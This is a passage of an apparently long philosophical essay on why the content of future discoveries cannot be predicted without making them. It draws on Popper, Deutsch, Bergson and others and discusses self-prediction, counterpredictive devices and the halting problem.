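# Why new knowledge cannot be predicted by a model that does not itself create it

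## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Karl Popper (1902–1994) was a philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows by guesswork and criticism. David Deutsch is a physicist at Oxford who takes much of his philosophy from Popper. Both argued that nobody can predict what a future discovery will say without, in effect, making the discovery. The claim covers machines as well as people. If a computer model could predict a new scientific theory, its output would already contain the theory. In a stronger version of the claim, the model would also have gone through the same creative process as the scientist it simulates.

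Popper's purpose was partly political. He was attacking historicism, his name for the view that social science can discover laws for predicting the course of history. He argued that history depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Deutsch calls a claim about the future that would need such knowledge "prophecy". According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he contrasts prophecy with prediction from what we know now.

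The claim can sound obviously true or obviously false, depending on what one takes "predict" and "knowledge" to mean.

### A forecaster in 1901

*The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, a 2020 post on a University of Turku blog, describes a case in which someone in 1901 asks a physicist to predict the general theory of relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. In 1901, Einstein was in his early twenties and had no university post. What could the physicist write down?

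She could write down the theory. Its core is Einstein's field equations, which relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in them. By writing those, she would predict general relativity, but she would also discover it, fourteen years before Einstein. Or she could write that some new theory of gravity will come, perhaps within twenty years. That is a real forecast, since it could turn out wrong, and she can make it without knowing what the new theory will say, but nobody could use it to compute a planet's orbit.

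Writing the equations would be a *content prediction*, which gives the content of a future discovery in enough detail to use it. An *occurrence prediction*, such as writing that a theory will come, states only that discoveries will come, or when, or how fast. People make occurrence predictions about science all the time and spend a lot of money on them. *Future of Science* (2021), a later post on the same blog, gives the example of fusion power. Nobody can say whether the expensive experiments now under way will lead to commercially useful fusion, but the case for funding them is that they have a good chance of settling the question.

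There is some middle ground. Astronomers in 1901 already knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, so the physicist could add that the new theory will account for Mercury. That narrows things down, but it describes the problem and leaves out the solution. Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, sketched the growth of knowledge as a chain:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

A problem (P1) prompts a tentative theory (TT), and criticism eliminates errors (EE) and raises new problems (P2). To predict the content of new knowledge, a model has to supply the tentative theory itself. The forecast "Somebody will explain Mercury's orbit" doesn't do this, because it is only about the problem.

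Sometimes even P1 does not exist yet. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so this conflict, one of the main problems that general relativity solved, did not yet exist in that form when the physicist sat down to write.

### Knowledge without a knower

Philosophers often count something as knowledge only if it is true and someone believes it. Popper and Deutsch drop both requirements, and the claim changes a good deal depending on whose usage one follows.

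Popper was interested in knowledge in what he called the objective sense, the kind that books contain and libraries store. He compared it to honey, which some bees make and store and others eat, and which is there in the comb whatever any particular bee is doing. Theories likewise stand in logical relations, such as contradiction, whether or not anybody has noticed. People may not fully understand the theories they produce. Popper's example is Erwin Schrödinger, who arguably did not fully understand his own equation until Max Born interpreted it statistically. A theory does not have to be true to count as objective knowledge, since Popper thought every theory tentative.

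In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch defines knowledge as information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, "tends to cause itself to remain so". His main example is a gene, which causes its surroundings to build another organism carrying the same gene, so that version persists while mutations and rivals drop out. The field equations persist for a roughly similar reason, since they keep surviving tests and physicists therefore keep teaching and reprinting them. Deutsch says he is adopting Popper's idea that knowledge needs no knowing subject, but the two definitions probably don't cover exactly the same things. A refuted theory in a library that nobody visits still belongs to Popper's objective knowledge, but it is less clear that it meets Deutsch's definition.

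Knowledge here means theories, proofs, designs and other ideas that solve problems. It can be wrong, and it can be stored in a book or a machine as well as in a mind. Suppose a computer in 1901 prints the field equations of general relativity on page 40,000 of its output, and nobody ever reads that far. On Popper's view, the output still contains the theory. The claim is about whether the knowledge exists, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine, or anyone else, understands the theory.

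In this claim, a *predictor* is any person, institution or machine that produces a forecast by a definite method, so lucky guesses don't count. Someone who fills notebooks with random symbols and happens to write down the field equations has not predicted anything. Popper made the same restriction when he denied that anybody could predict the growth of knowledge by scientific means.

### Determinism and prediction

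A natural objection is that Einstein's brain was a physical object, so if the laws of physics determined everything it did, someone in 1901 with enough data and computing power could have predicted general relativity, which he completed in 1915.

This objection rests on *determinism*, the view that the laws of nature and the present state of the world together fix every later state. In symbols, if U(t₀) is the complete state of the universe in 1901, the laws give a rule f such that U(t) = f(U(t₀), t) for every later time t. The famous picture of determinism comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and that can analyse all these data. One formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest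 atom, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought that science moves towards this intelligence but always stays infinitely far from it, which is why we need probabilities.

If Laplace's calculator were given the state of the world in 1901, it could predict every mark of ink on Einstein's manuscript of November 1915. This does not straightforwardly refute Popper and Deutsch, because those marks include the field equations, so the calculator would then have general relativity as knowledge in Popper's objective sense. The calculator also has to start with the true laws of nature, so for a discovery in fundamental physics it has the answer, or a better one, before it computes anything. A new drug or a new proof is therefore a cleaner test case.

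Determinism is a claim about what the laws of nature fix, while *predictability* is about what some predictor can find out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that the two have no logical connection for humans and other finite predictors. A finite predictor may fail in a deterministic world if the system is chaotic, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. Parts of a world without determinism could also be highly predictable.

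Popper's work makes it easy to confuse the arguments about knowledge with indeterminism. In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper, an indeterminist, defined determinism in terms of predictability and argued that even classical physics leaves the future open. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, traces his confidence that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge to this indeterminism, on which the world is more like a cloud than a clock and so long-range forecasts fail. That would be a reason to doubt forecasts of nearly everything, including elections and weather. The arguments about knowledge are more specific, and one can state all of them for a deterministic world.

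### Where the predictor stands

Laplace's calculator also never tells anyone what it has worked out, and nothing it does changes the world it describes.

Most real forecasters are *embedded predictors*, meaning that they are part of the system they predict and their forecasts can affect the outcome. If the physicist of 1901 publishes the field equations, Einstein can read them, and the discovery of 1915 never happens, at least not as a discovery. An *outside predictor* does not affect what it predicts, though it can be inside the universe. For example, an astronomer on a distant planet who watches the Earth through an extremely powerful telescope and never sends a signal is an outside predictor of our science.

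Whether a predictor counts as embedded can depend on the question. In *The Open Universe*, Jenann Ismael imagines filling a computer with every fact we have and asking it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It cannot answer truthfully, because displaying "no" makes the correct answer "yes", and displaying "yes" makes it "no". Yet the question is about an ordinary physical fact, and any other computer could get it right. The first computer fails because displaying an answer changes the fact it was asked about.

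*Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) summarises Popper's claim as being about predicting the growth of knowledge "from within the world". On this summary, the claim is about predictors that are part of the world they predict. The more ambitious claim about simulations must also cover predictors outside that world, so it requires a different argument.

### Three arguments that look like one

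People who defend the unpredictability of knowledge often slide between three arguments. They have different premises, and they would establish different things.

**(A) Anyone who can state a future idea already has it.** This is the argument of the 1901 case. Predicting the content of general relativity requires stating the theory, so whoever makes the prediction already has it. Popper argued, more briefly, that anyone who could predict tomorrow's discoveries by scientific means could make them today.

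If (A) is sound, no community can make a content prediction of a discovery it has not yet made. The argument makes no assumptions about brains, computers or physical laws, and it does not rule out occurrence predictions. The astronomer on the distant planet may have known general relativity for a thousand years and may correctly forecast that the Earth will find it around 1915. Her forecast is consistent with (A), which implies only that she already has the theory.

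**(B) No predictor can in general predict its own future results.** The problem arises when a method of prediction is applied to itself. Popper thought he could prove this claim for any scientific predictor, human or machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he then applied it to whole societies, arguing that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. "In general" means that no predictor has a method that works for all of its own future results. Some correct self-predictions are still possible. For example, a program that always prints 0 can contain a correct forecast of its own output.

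If (B) is sound, it covers more than (A) in one respect, because a "result" need not be a new idea. It could be the yes or no at the end of a long calculation, which anyone can state in advance without discovering anything. But (B) applies only to self-prediction, so it does not rule out that one predictor could forecast the results of another that it never disturbs.

**(C) An outside predictor must run the process it predicts.** Prediction usually works by leaving things out. Laplace tells how the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated when Halley's comet would next pass closest to the sun, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. The calculation was immense, but it ignored nearly everything about the comet, including its ice, dust and tail. The idea behind (C) is that creative thought can't be predicted with such a simplified model. To predict what Einstein would write in 1915, a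 simulation would have to work through the same problems, try the same ideas, and reject the ones he rejected for the same reasons.

If (C) is sound, an outside predictor with the necessary data and computing power can still predict discoveries, but it cannot save computation by leaving the thinking out of its model. Of the three arguments, (C) depends most on facts about how creative processes work, because it holds only if no shortcut or alternative route leads to the same answer.

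### Having the knowledge and repeating the discovery

These arguments support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The *weak conclusion* is that the predictor must acquire the knowledge it predicts. The *strong conclusion* is that the predictor must be a *replica* of the original process, meaning a simulation that contains the relevant steps of that process and so does the same thing.

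Imagine two machines that both print the field equations in 1901. One simulates Einstein, year by year, through the work of 1905 and a decade of struggling with gravity, until the simulated Einstein writes down the equations. The other has never heard of Einstein. It searches systematically through possible theories of gravity and keeps those that agree with Newton where Newton works and also get Mercury right. Both machines possess general relativity when they finish, so both fit the weak conclusion. Only the simulation is a replica. (The search machine would need some further way to know that Einstein, or anybody else, was going to find the same theory. Without that it has made a discovery and has not yet made a forecast.)

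Argument (A) can establish only the weak conclusion, because it leaves open how the predictor got the idea. The strong conclusion requires (C). Argument (B) establishes neither conclusion, because it concerns what a predictor cannot do rather than what a successful one must contain.

Even the weak conclusion does not quite establish that a predictor must *create* the knowledge it predicts. The astronomer with the telescope may have learned general relativity at school, in which case she can use it to forecast what people on Earth will discover without having created it. A predictor has to create the knowledge only if it does not yet exist anywhere the predictor could get it from. This was the case for the physicist in 1901, who could have the theory only by coming up with it herself.

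## Why stating a future idea means already having it

The best-known statement of argument (A) is in Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper dated the book's main thesis to the winter of 1919–20. He read a version of the text at a friend's house in Brussels in 1936, and *Economica* published the text in 1944 and 1945, after a philosophy journal had rejected it. By 1957 he thought it had shown only that historicism was a poor method that produced no results, so he wrote the preface to add a refutation.

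The usual example of a historicist in Popper's sense is Marx, who expected capitalism to give way to socialism. Other philosophers use "historicism" for something close to the opposite, the view that every period and culture is unique. Herbert Marcuse complained about this in a 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, and added that he often couldn't tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. Popper had more or less conceded this in advance. He wrote that he had made up arguments for historicism that no historicist had offered, so as to have a position worth attacking. The refutation in the preface doesn't depend on who the historicists were, because it applies to anyone who claims to foretell history by scientific means. It has five steps:

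1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no "theoretical history", a science of historical development that would support predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are pursuing an aim that nobody can achieve, and historicism collapses.

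Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as a by-product of material conditions would have to accept step 1. He called step 2 decisive and defended it briefly by saying that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had formed a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

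Popper considered this reasoning sound but admitted it was not a logical proof. For a proof, he referred readers to a separate, complicated argument about self-prediction (argument B).

Popper also allowed a good deal of social prediction. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. McDonough's example is forecasting a year's growth after a precisely specified tax cut, barring catastrophes. Popper claimed to rule out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge can affect the events predicted. That qualification matters a lot for step 3.

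### Bergson's play and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Henri Bergson had already made a similar point about art. In *Le possible et le réel* (1930), he recalls that during the First World War someone asked him how he imagined the great play of tomorrow. Bergson replied that if he knew what it would be, he would write it. He thought his questioner pictured the play as already lying in a cupboard of possibilities, to which a philosopher might have the key.

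Bergson answered that "possible" has two meanings. *Hamlet* was possible before Shakespeare wrote it in the sense that nothing insurmountable prevented it, just as an open level crossing lets people cross without telling you who will. It doesn't follow that *Hamlet* was possible in the second sense, of already existing as an idea. A mind that had conceived *Hamlet* in full would have created it by doing so.

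So far this is the weak conclusion, that the predictor must have what it predicts. Bergson goes further and argues that, as we fill in the details of the play, we have to imagine Shakespeare's predecessor thinking and feeling everything Shakespeare will think and feel, until the predecessor has the same body and soul and is Shakespeare. That is at least as strong as the strong conclusion, and it doesn't follow. Someone could have the text of *Hamlet* without having Shakespeare's life. This is obvious with theories, since Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus without being the same man.

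In *Bergson on Possibility and Novelty*, Sinclair (2014) says that Bergson's conclusion about original art seems inevitable if we equate what is possible with what someone can conceive. But he points out that Bergson never explains how the two are related or distinguishes logical from physical possibility.

The biologist Peter Medawar argued that to predict an idea is to have it, and that once we have it we can no longer predict it. He invited his audience to try completing a sentence that predicts what new theory someone will propose at a future scientific meeting. Completing the prediction requires stating the theory, and anyone who states it has already proposed it.

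Alasdair MacIntyre tells a similar story in *After Virtue*, crediting Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes its rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre's stated claim, which *Future of Science* quotes, is narrower than Popper's. It covers only inventions and discoveries that consist essentially of working out a radically new concept. Discovering a new comet would not count, because astronomers already have the concept of a comet.

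Nicholas Rescher, another philosopher, thought that we can't predict even the questions future scientists will ask, because those questions will depend on new concepts. His example, as reported in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, was that the ancient Romans couldn't predict the electronic computer's effects on society because they had no idea of such a machine. Rescher also said that Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without learning our science from the ground up. This suggests that Aristotle lacked the intervening science rather than the capacity to understand it, and that a patient enough teacher could have taught him, though nobody in his time knew enough to do so.

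### The contradiction, step by step

These examples are persuasive, but none is a proof. One way to make the argument rigorous is to use "know" in the philosophers' strict sense, in which nobody can know a falsehood. Popper did not use the word this way.

Let p be a specific claim, such as that a certain compound kills the malaria parasite. K₁p means "someone knows p today", and K₂p means "someone knows p tomorrow". Suppose nobody knows p today, but a forecaster knows today that someone will know it tomorrow.

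1. The forecaster knows that someone will know p tomorrow: K₁(K₂p).
2. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if someone knows p tomorrow, p is true: K₂p → p.
3. The forecaster knows step 2, because it follows from what "know" means.
4. From steps 1 and 3 she can deduce p.
5. Someone who competently deduces a claim from things she knows also knows the claim. So she knows p today: K₁p.
6. But p was new tomorrow, so nobody knows it today: ¬K₁p. This contradicts step 5.

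The proof works only if p is a claim whose truth doesn't change from day to day. For example, on Monday I know that tomorrow I will know that "today is Tuesday" is true, but that sentence is false on Monday. The proof also assumes that the forecaster actually performs the deduction, which is a small assumption because the deduction takes only one step.

The proof does not rule out knowing that there will be *some* discovery. Compare two claims:

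- K₁(there is a new p such that K₂p)
- There is a new p such that K₁(K₂p)

In the first case, the forecaster knows that somebody will discover something. This is an occurrence prediction, and it is consistent. In the second, there is a particular new claim that she knows somebody will know. Only the second case leads to the contradiction. The two are easy to confuse in English because "she knows that they will discover something" and "she knows what they will discover" sound similar.

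So the proof works for knowledge in the strict sense, but step 2 fails for knowledge in Popper's sense, which can be false. For example, a doctor in 1800 might notice that his colleagues like any theory that blames fevers on bad air. He could then write out a new theory of this kind in detail and, while considering it nonsense, forecast that they will accept something just like it within ten years. If they do, he has correctly predicted the content of new knowledge in Popper's sense without ever believing it. There is no contradiction, because he can't deduce that a theory is true from the fact that people will accept it.

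But the doctor had to write out the theory. He had the idea in 1800, even though he rejected it, and when his colleagues came up with it later, it was new only to them. This suggests a version of the argument that doesn't mention truth or belief:

- A content prediction states a future idea in enough detail to use it.
- Anyone who states an idea in that much detail has had to conceive it.
- So by the time the prediction exists, the idea exists too.

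For a machine, "conceive" can simply mean producing the idea by a definite method, since knowledge in the objective sense doesn't require anyone to understand it. This version of the argument is much less impressive than a proof by contradiction, but it is enough for (A), and it holds whether or not the idea is good.

The strict version also has trouble with proofs in mathematics. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" around 1637, and Andrew Wiles finished a proof in 1994. Suppose somebody in 1980 had known that a proof was coming. By the six steps above, she would have known then that the theorem was true. She would still have had no idea how to prove it, and the proof was what mathematicians were missing. She could have stated the theorem but not the proof, and a forecaster has only the part of a future discovery that she can state.

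*Future of Science* describes another version that concerns justification instead of concepts, similar to one Maurice Finocchiaro published in 1973. Suppose theory T implies that scientists will discover D. If we don't already believe D, the argument goes, we don't have enough justification for T. After the discovery, D may justify T, but by then it is too late to predict D.

In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet and where it was. Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune. Newton's theory had plenty of support before anyone saw the planet, so Le Verrier had good reason to believe the planet existed. Finocchiaro's kind of argument therefore seems too strong if it rules out justified prediction of anything new. One could reply that Le Verrier's calculation was the discovery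 and that Galle confirmed it. Historians do often credit Le Verrier with the discovery, as (A) would lead us to expect, because he had already found the planet by calculation when he could say what astronomers would find.

### A cure for malaria

Many forecasts refer to a discovery without stating it. "Someone will find a new cure for malaria" describes a drug by what it will do, and the forecaster need not know anything about its chemistry. When the Chinese government started a programme to find new malaria drugs in 1967, its organisers could say they wanted a drug that worked against resistant parasites. In the early 1970s, Tu Youyou's team found one, artemisinin, in sweet wormwood. The organisers' description already fit artemisinin in 1967, but nobody could have treated a patient using only that description.

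The argument doesn't apply to descriptions like this, because they state the problem without the solution. But a forecast can also include part of the solution. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 had added that the drug would come from a plant. That would have saved some work. Naming sweet wormwood would have saved much more, and if she had added that the drug must be extracted at low temperature because heat destroys it, a competent chemist could have done the rest. At some point in this sequence, the forecast becomes the discovery. I don't think there is a sharp line, but (A) doesn't require one, because each useful detail she adds is a part of the discovery that she already has.

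Rescher pointed out that, other things being equal, the more informative a forecast is, the less secure it is. We might estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards. Forecasts of science can also be made safer by leaving out detail. Precision only makes a guess at the tree's height riskier, but (A) implies that a sufficiently precise forecast of a cure also gives people the cure.

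### Is the argument true by definition?

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, objects that Popper makes his claim true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have and we don't, then we can't have any of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Gordon says, Popper hasn't shown that people will ever know things that we don't know now. If someone does predict what people will later accept, it doesn't count as future knowledge under Popper's definition.

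Gordon is right that logic alone can't show that there will be new knowledge. But Popper's claim is conditional. He says that if human knowledge grows, we can't anticipate it. Gordon shares the empirical assumption that it grows, and says he would bet that things we don't know now will influence history. He denies that Popper can establish this by a logical argument. This is a fair criticism of Popper's boast that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", since step 1 is a claim about how history works.

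Although (A) is true by definition, it is still useful. Suppose a research institute offers to tell a government what theories physicists will discover in the next century. (A) implies that the institute is offering to do the next century's physics, so the government should expect it to need physicists, and probably laboratories. The institute can't tell the government what a new theory is without first discovering it, so each success moves a discovery to an earlier date.

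Veli Virmajoki, the philosopher behind the Turku posts, accepts that the arguments are strong but thinks they matter less than they seem to. In *Future of Science*, he objects that they assume the exact results are the most important thing to know about future science, when one can also ask how much science could change, and why. He proposes using a general theory of how science develops to lay out scenarios. One such theory is Thomas Kuhn's, in which a science works within one dominant framework, or paradigm, until unsolved problems lead to a revolution. Virmajoki applies this theory to the debate over whether to build the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the largest particle accelerator at CERN. Physicists might build it and find what current theories lead them to expect, nothing significant, or results that undermine the foundations of particle physics. Or they might spend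 the money on different experiments.

These scenarios are compatible with (A), because none of them specifies what the new physics would be. They can still help someone decide whether to pay for a collider. Virmajoki himself raises a further difficulty in *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*. Anyone who estimates the future of science has to rely on present science while supposing that a different science may replace it. He suggests comparing several theories of how science works, without treating any of them as true.

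### From unpredictable knowledge to unpredictable history

Step 3 of Popper's argument moves from knowledge to history. Critics have doubted his reasoning for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and he returned to the subject in 1985. Eerik Lagerspetz defended the argument against some of its critics in 2004 but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. His conclusion is understandable, because Popper's argument applies to the future only if step 1 continues to hold, and "knowledge will go on strongly influencing history" is a general claim about the course of history.

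Popper's argument also has a logical gap, because an outcome can be predictable even if nobody can predict something that strongly influences it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times. Nobody can predict the sequence, which completely determines the share of heads, yet we can predict with great confidence that the share will be between 48.5 and 51.5 per cent. Popper needs a further premise, that the course of history depends on *which* ideas people have and not only on, say, how quickly they have them.

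Thomas Malthus is a good test. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply can at best grow by the same fixed amount in each such period. If both start at 1, then after t years

population = 2^(t/25), food = 1 + t/25.

After 200 years the population would be 256 and the food supply 9. But Malthus expected hunger, disease and other checks to hold the population down to what the land could feed. In fact, the world's population has grown from about one billion in his time to more than eight billion, and people on average eat better than they did then.

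McDonough uses Malthus to illustrate the inference to step 3. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. This is a fair account of his error, because his formula for food contains a hidden forecast about knowledge, that farmers will never learn to increase production by more than the same amount every 25 years.

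But Malthus may not have needed a *content* prediction. To get the food supply right, he only had to know roughly how fast harvests would grow, not how to make synthetic fertiliser. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers Malthus was answering, had predicted that better farming would let smaller plots produce more food. Condorcet knew no more about synthetic fertiliser than Malthus did. Whether he had good grounds for his optimism is debatable, but (A) did not rule out his being right.

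Marx is a better case for Popper. McDonough points out that Marx's books added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution. What they did depended on which ideas they had, so knowing how quickly ideas arrive isn't enough to predict it. Gordon replies that Popper's argument leaves room for knowing some things about the future, and that the end of capitalism might be one of them. That is logically possible, but anyone who claims to know that capitalism will end would have to show that no future idea could save it, and it is hard to see how one could check this for ideas that nobody has had.

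This creates a problem for social scientists who want to test their theories by prediction. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, agrees that additions to scientific knowledge should survive tests of predictive success. If an unforeseen invention can spoil a forecast, a failed forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the theory behind it was wrong. An economist can say in advance which technology she is assuming, which makes her prediction the conditional kind that Popper allowed, but she can't say what will happen after an invention she hasn't thought of.

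A few predictions hold whatever people discover. If the population doubled every 25 years from today, human bodies would outweigh the Earth in about 1,100 years. No advance in farming could make that possible, and we can know this without knowing what future farming will be like. Malthus underestimated how much food people would learn to grow, but he was right that no population can keep doubling like that on one planet.

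## Why a predictor cannot predict its own future results

Argument (B) is the proof that Popper left out of his 1957 preface. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor can "possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results", as quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?* Popper had already published a version in 1950, in a two-part paper called "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", and he reworked it for *The Open Universe* (1982). Later writers have mostly kept his conclusion but replaced his proofs with a much simpler argument about a lamp that does the opposite of whatever anyone forecasts.

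### A predictor with a body

Popper attacked what he called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that somebody inside the world could in principle calculate any event in advance, as precisely as they liked. Laplace's intelligence can't test this doctrine because it has no body and no place in the world, so Popper replaced it with a machine. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2025) describes Popper's predictor as equipped with every universal law of physics and able to do all the relevant mathematics, but also as a physical object that is part of the system it has to predict. In Popper's 1950 paper, the predictor works by reproducing an earlier state of affairs in a second system, so that the event happens again there.

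A physical machine needs time to calculate and somewhere to write its answer. Suppose that at nine o'clock it has to predict its own complete state at noon. It first needs a description of its state at nine, but writing the description adds marks to its memory that the description leaves out. Recording those marks makes more marks, so the description is never complete. The narrator of *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble with his autobiography, because after a year of writing he has only reached the first day of his life.

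This argument is weaker than it looks, because a program can describe itself. It can print its own complete text, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can always obtain its own description and calculate with it. Popper's difficulty arises when the machine has to list its whole working state mark by mark, including the marks that make up the list. If it takes more than one mark to describe a mark, no list can be long enough to describe itself. The machine could use a shorter description, such as "my memory will contain whatever this program prints", but somebody would have to run the program to find out what it prints.

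*Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) recounts Thomas Breuer's 1995 proof that no observer can distinguish all the states of a system that contains the observer as a proper part. For example, if the observer has 10 possible states and the rest of the system has 5, the whole system can be in 50 different states, but the observer has only 10 with which to tell them apart.

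### Right but late

In *The Open Universe*, Popper gave time a larger role in his argument, which runs roughly as follows. He assumes that the predictor always answers explicit questions correctly, that it takes time to answer, and that longer answers take longer. One machine gets a problem that will keep it busy from nine until noon. Also at nine, an identical machine is asked to state in full what condition the first will be in when it finishes. Because the first machine's answer is part of its condition by noon, the second machine's answer must include it and much else. The second answer is therefore longer and arrives after noon. A machine that can't forecast an exact copy of itself in time can't forecast itself in time either.

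Popper needed the assumption about length, but it doesn't apply to every forecast. Some calculations run for hours and end in a single "yes". A forecast of whether the answer will be yes is as short as the answer, so the argument doesn't show that it must come late.

Popper used Gödel's work to argue that a predictor can't predict how it will deal with certain questions. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. In particular, such a system can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a predictor at nine whether it will be able to settle, at noon, if all the information it has by then is consistent. The noon question is undecidable for the machine, so he argued that it can't work out at nine how it will deal with that question, even though what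 it does at noon is an ordinary physical event.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that a predictor cannot predict its own future results. It describes a predictor that prints an error message whenever anybody asks it a mathematical question. At nine, this predictor can correctly predict that it will print the error message in response to a mathematical question at noon. It cannot answer the question, but the argument was about predicting physical events, and printing the message is a physical event. Rummens and Cuypers add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments were not fully convincing.

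### A society of predictors

To use this result against historicism, Popper had to extend it from single machines to societies. Suppose two scientists each try to forecast what the other will discover, and they read each other's forecasts. Each forecast then affects the discoveries it is about. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father set off the events of the myth by trying to escape a prophecy. As Takács explains Popper's reasoning, once a system gets information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the two have to count as one system. By the same reasoning, a thousand scientists who read the same journals form one large predictor, which can't fully predict itself.

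To avoid this, a forecaster would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information about society in and lets nothing out. Even if an institute locked its forecasts in a safe, a forecast of the whole society would have to include the institute's own decision to keep them there. That decision may depend on what the institute learns in the meantime, such as a cure for a disease, which would be hard to withhold.

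This extension is reasonable, but it only covers a society's forecast of itself as a whole. One member can still privately predict what another will do, as chess players and parents often do.

### Blue and red

The two-lamp version of the argument does not use Gödel's results and makes almost no assumptions about time. Takács adapts it from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a blue lamp and a red lamp, and exactly one of them will light at noon. At 11:59, a predictor must announce which one by pressing a blue or a red button. The world is deterministic, and the predictor has a complete description of the box, knows every law of physics, and has unlimited computing power. The box contains a small circuit that detects which button the predictor has pressed and lights the lamp of the other color.

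The predictor can reason as follows:

1. If I press blue, the circuit will light red, and I will be wrong.
2. If I press red, the circuit will light blue, and I will be wrong.
3. There is no third button.

More information doesn't help, because the predictor already understands the circuit perfectly. Rummens and Cuypers write P for the announcement and A for what the device does. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the wiring makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

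This device, called a counterpredictive device, is simple to build, and switching it on creates no contradiction. Suppose the predictor's rule is to press blue whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then it presses blue and the red lamp lights. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this, including the predictor. It could write "red" on a slip of paper, leave it in a drawer, and be correct, but it can't give that answer through the button without making it wrong.

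The failure depends on three conditions:

- **Embedded predictor.** The predictor is part of the same universe as the box, and its announcement is a physical event there.
- **Revealed forecast.** The forecast reaches the box before noon.
- **Contrary response.** The box does the opposite of what the forecast says.

Dropping any of them makes a correct forecast possible. (Rummens and Cuypers count everything inside the universe as embedded. In their terms, the astronomer who watches the Earth through a telescope is embedded too, but she escapes the trap because she never sends a signal.)

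They explain the difference between a predictor inside the universe and one outside it by counting equations. Let U₀ be the initial state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, U₀ fixes both the announcement, P, and the state of the lamp, A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. A demon outside the universe makes its own forecast, P\*, and wants P\* = A. That gives three equations for three unknowns, so the demon can solve for P\*. The embedded predictor needs P = A, but g and h already determine both, which leaves three equations for two unknowns. The equations can still be consistent, and often are. When astronomers predict the position of Jupiter, for example, the gravitational effect of their computers on the planet is far too small to matter.

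### Does anybody have to reveal the forecast?

The philosopher Michael Scriven, who started much of the debate in 1965, described a case in which the prediction is not announced. A person has the same information and ability to calculate as the predictor, so she works out what it will predict and does something else. Scriven took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour, but it doesn't seem essentially human, since the circuit in the box defeats predictions too. Rummens and Cuypers also point out that Scriven confused what the information logically implies with what the predictor can deduce from it. The information may imply what the person will do even if the predictor can't carry out the deduction without defeating it.

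Several philosophers replied to Scriven that if the predictor can allow for the person's contrary plan, and the person can allow for that in turn, the outcome might depend on who calculates faster. Speed doesn't matter in the two-lamp example, because the predictor must press a button at 11:59 and the circuit then has a minute to respond.

Victor Gijsbers, in a paper first published in 2021, built a stronger version of Scriven's idea on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Undecidability everywhere?* tells the proof as a story about prediction. Suppose there were such a program, called PREDICT. Write another program, A, that takes any program B as its input and does this:

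1. It makes a copy of B and asks PREDICT whether B stops when it gets its own text as input.
2. If PREDICT answers "it stops", A goes into an endless loop.
3. If PREDICT answers "it runs for ever", A stops.

With its own text as input, A runs for ever if PREDICT predicts that it will stop, and stops if PREDICT predicts that it will run for ever. PREDICT is wrong in both cases, so no PREDICT can always be right.

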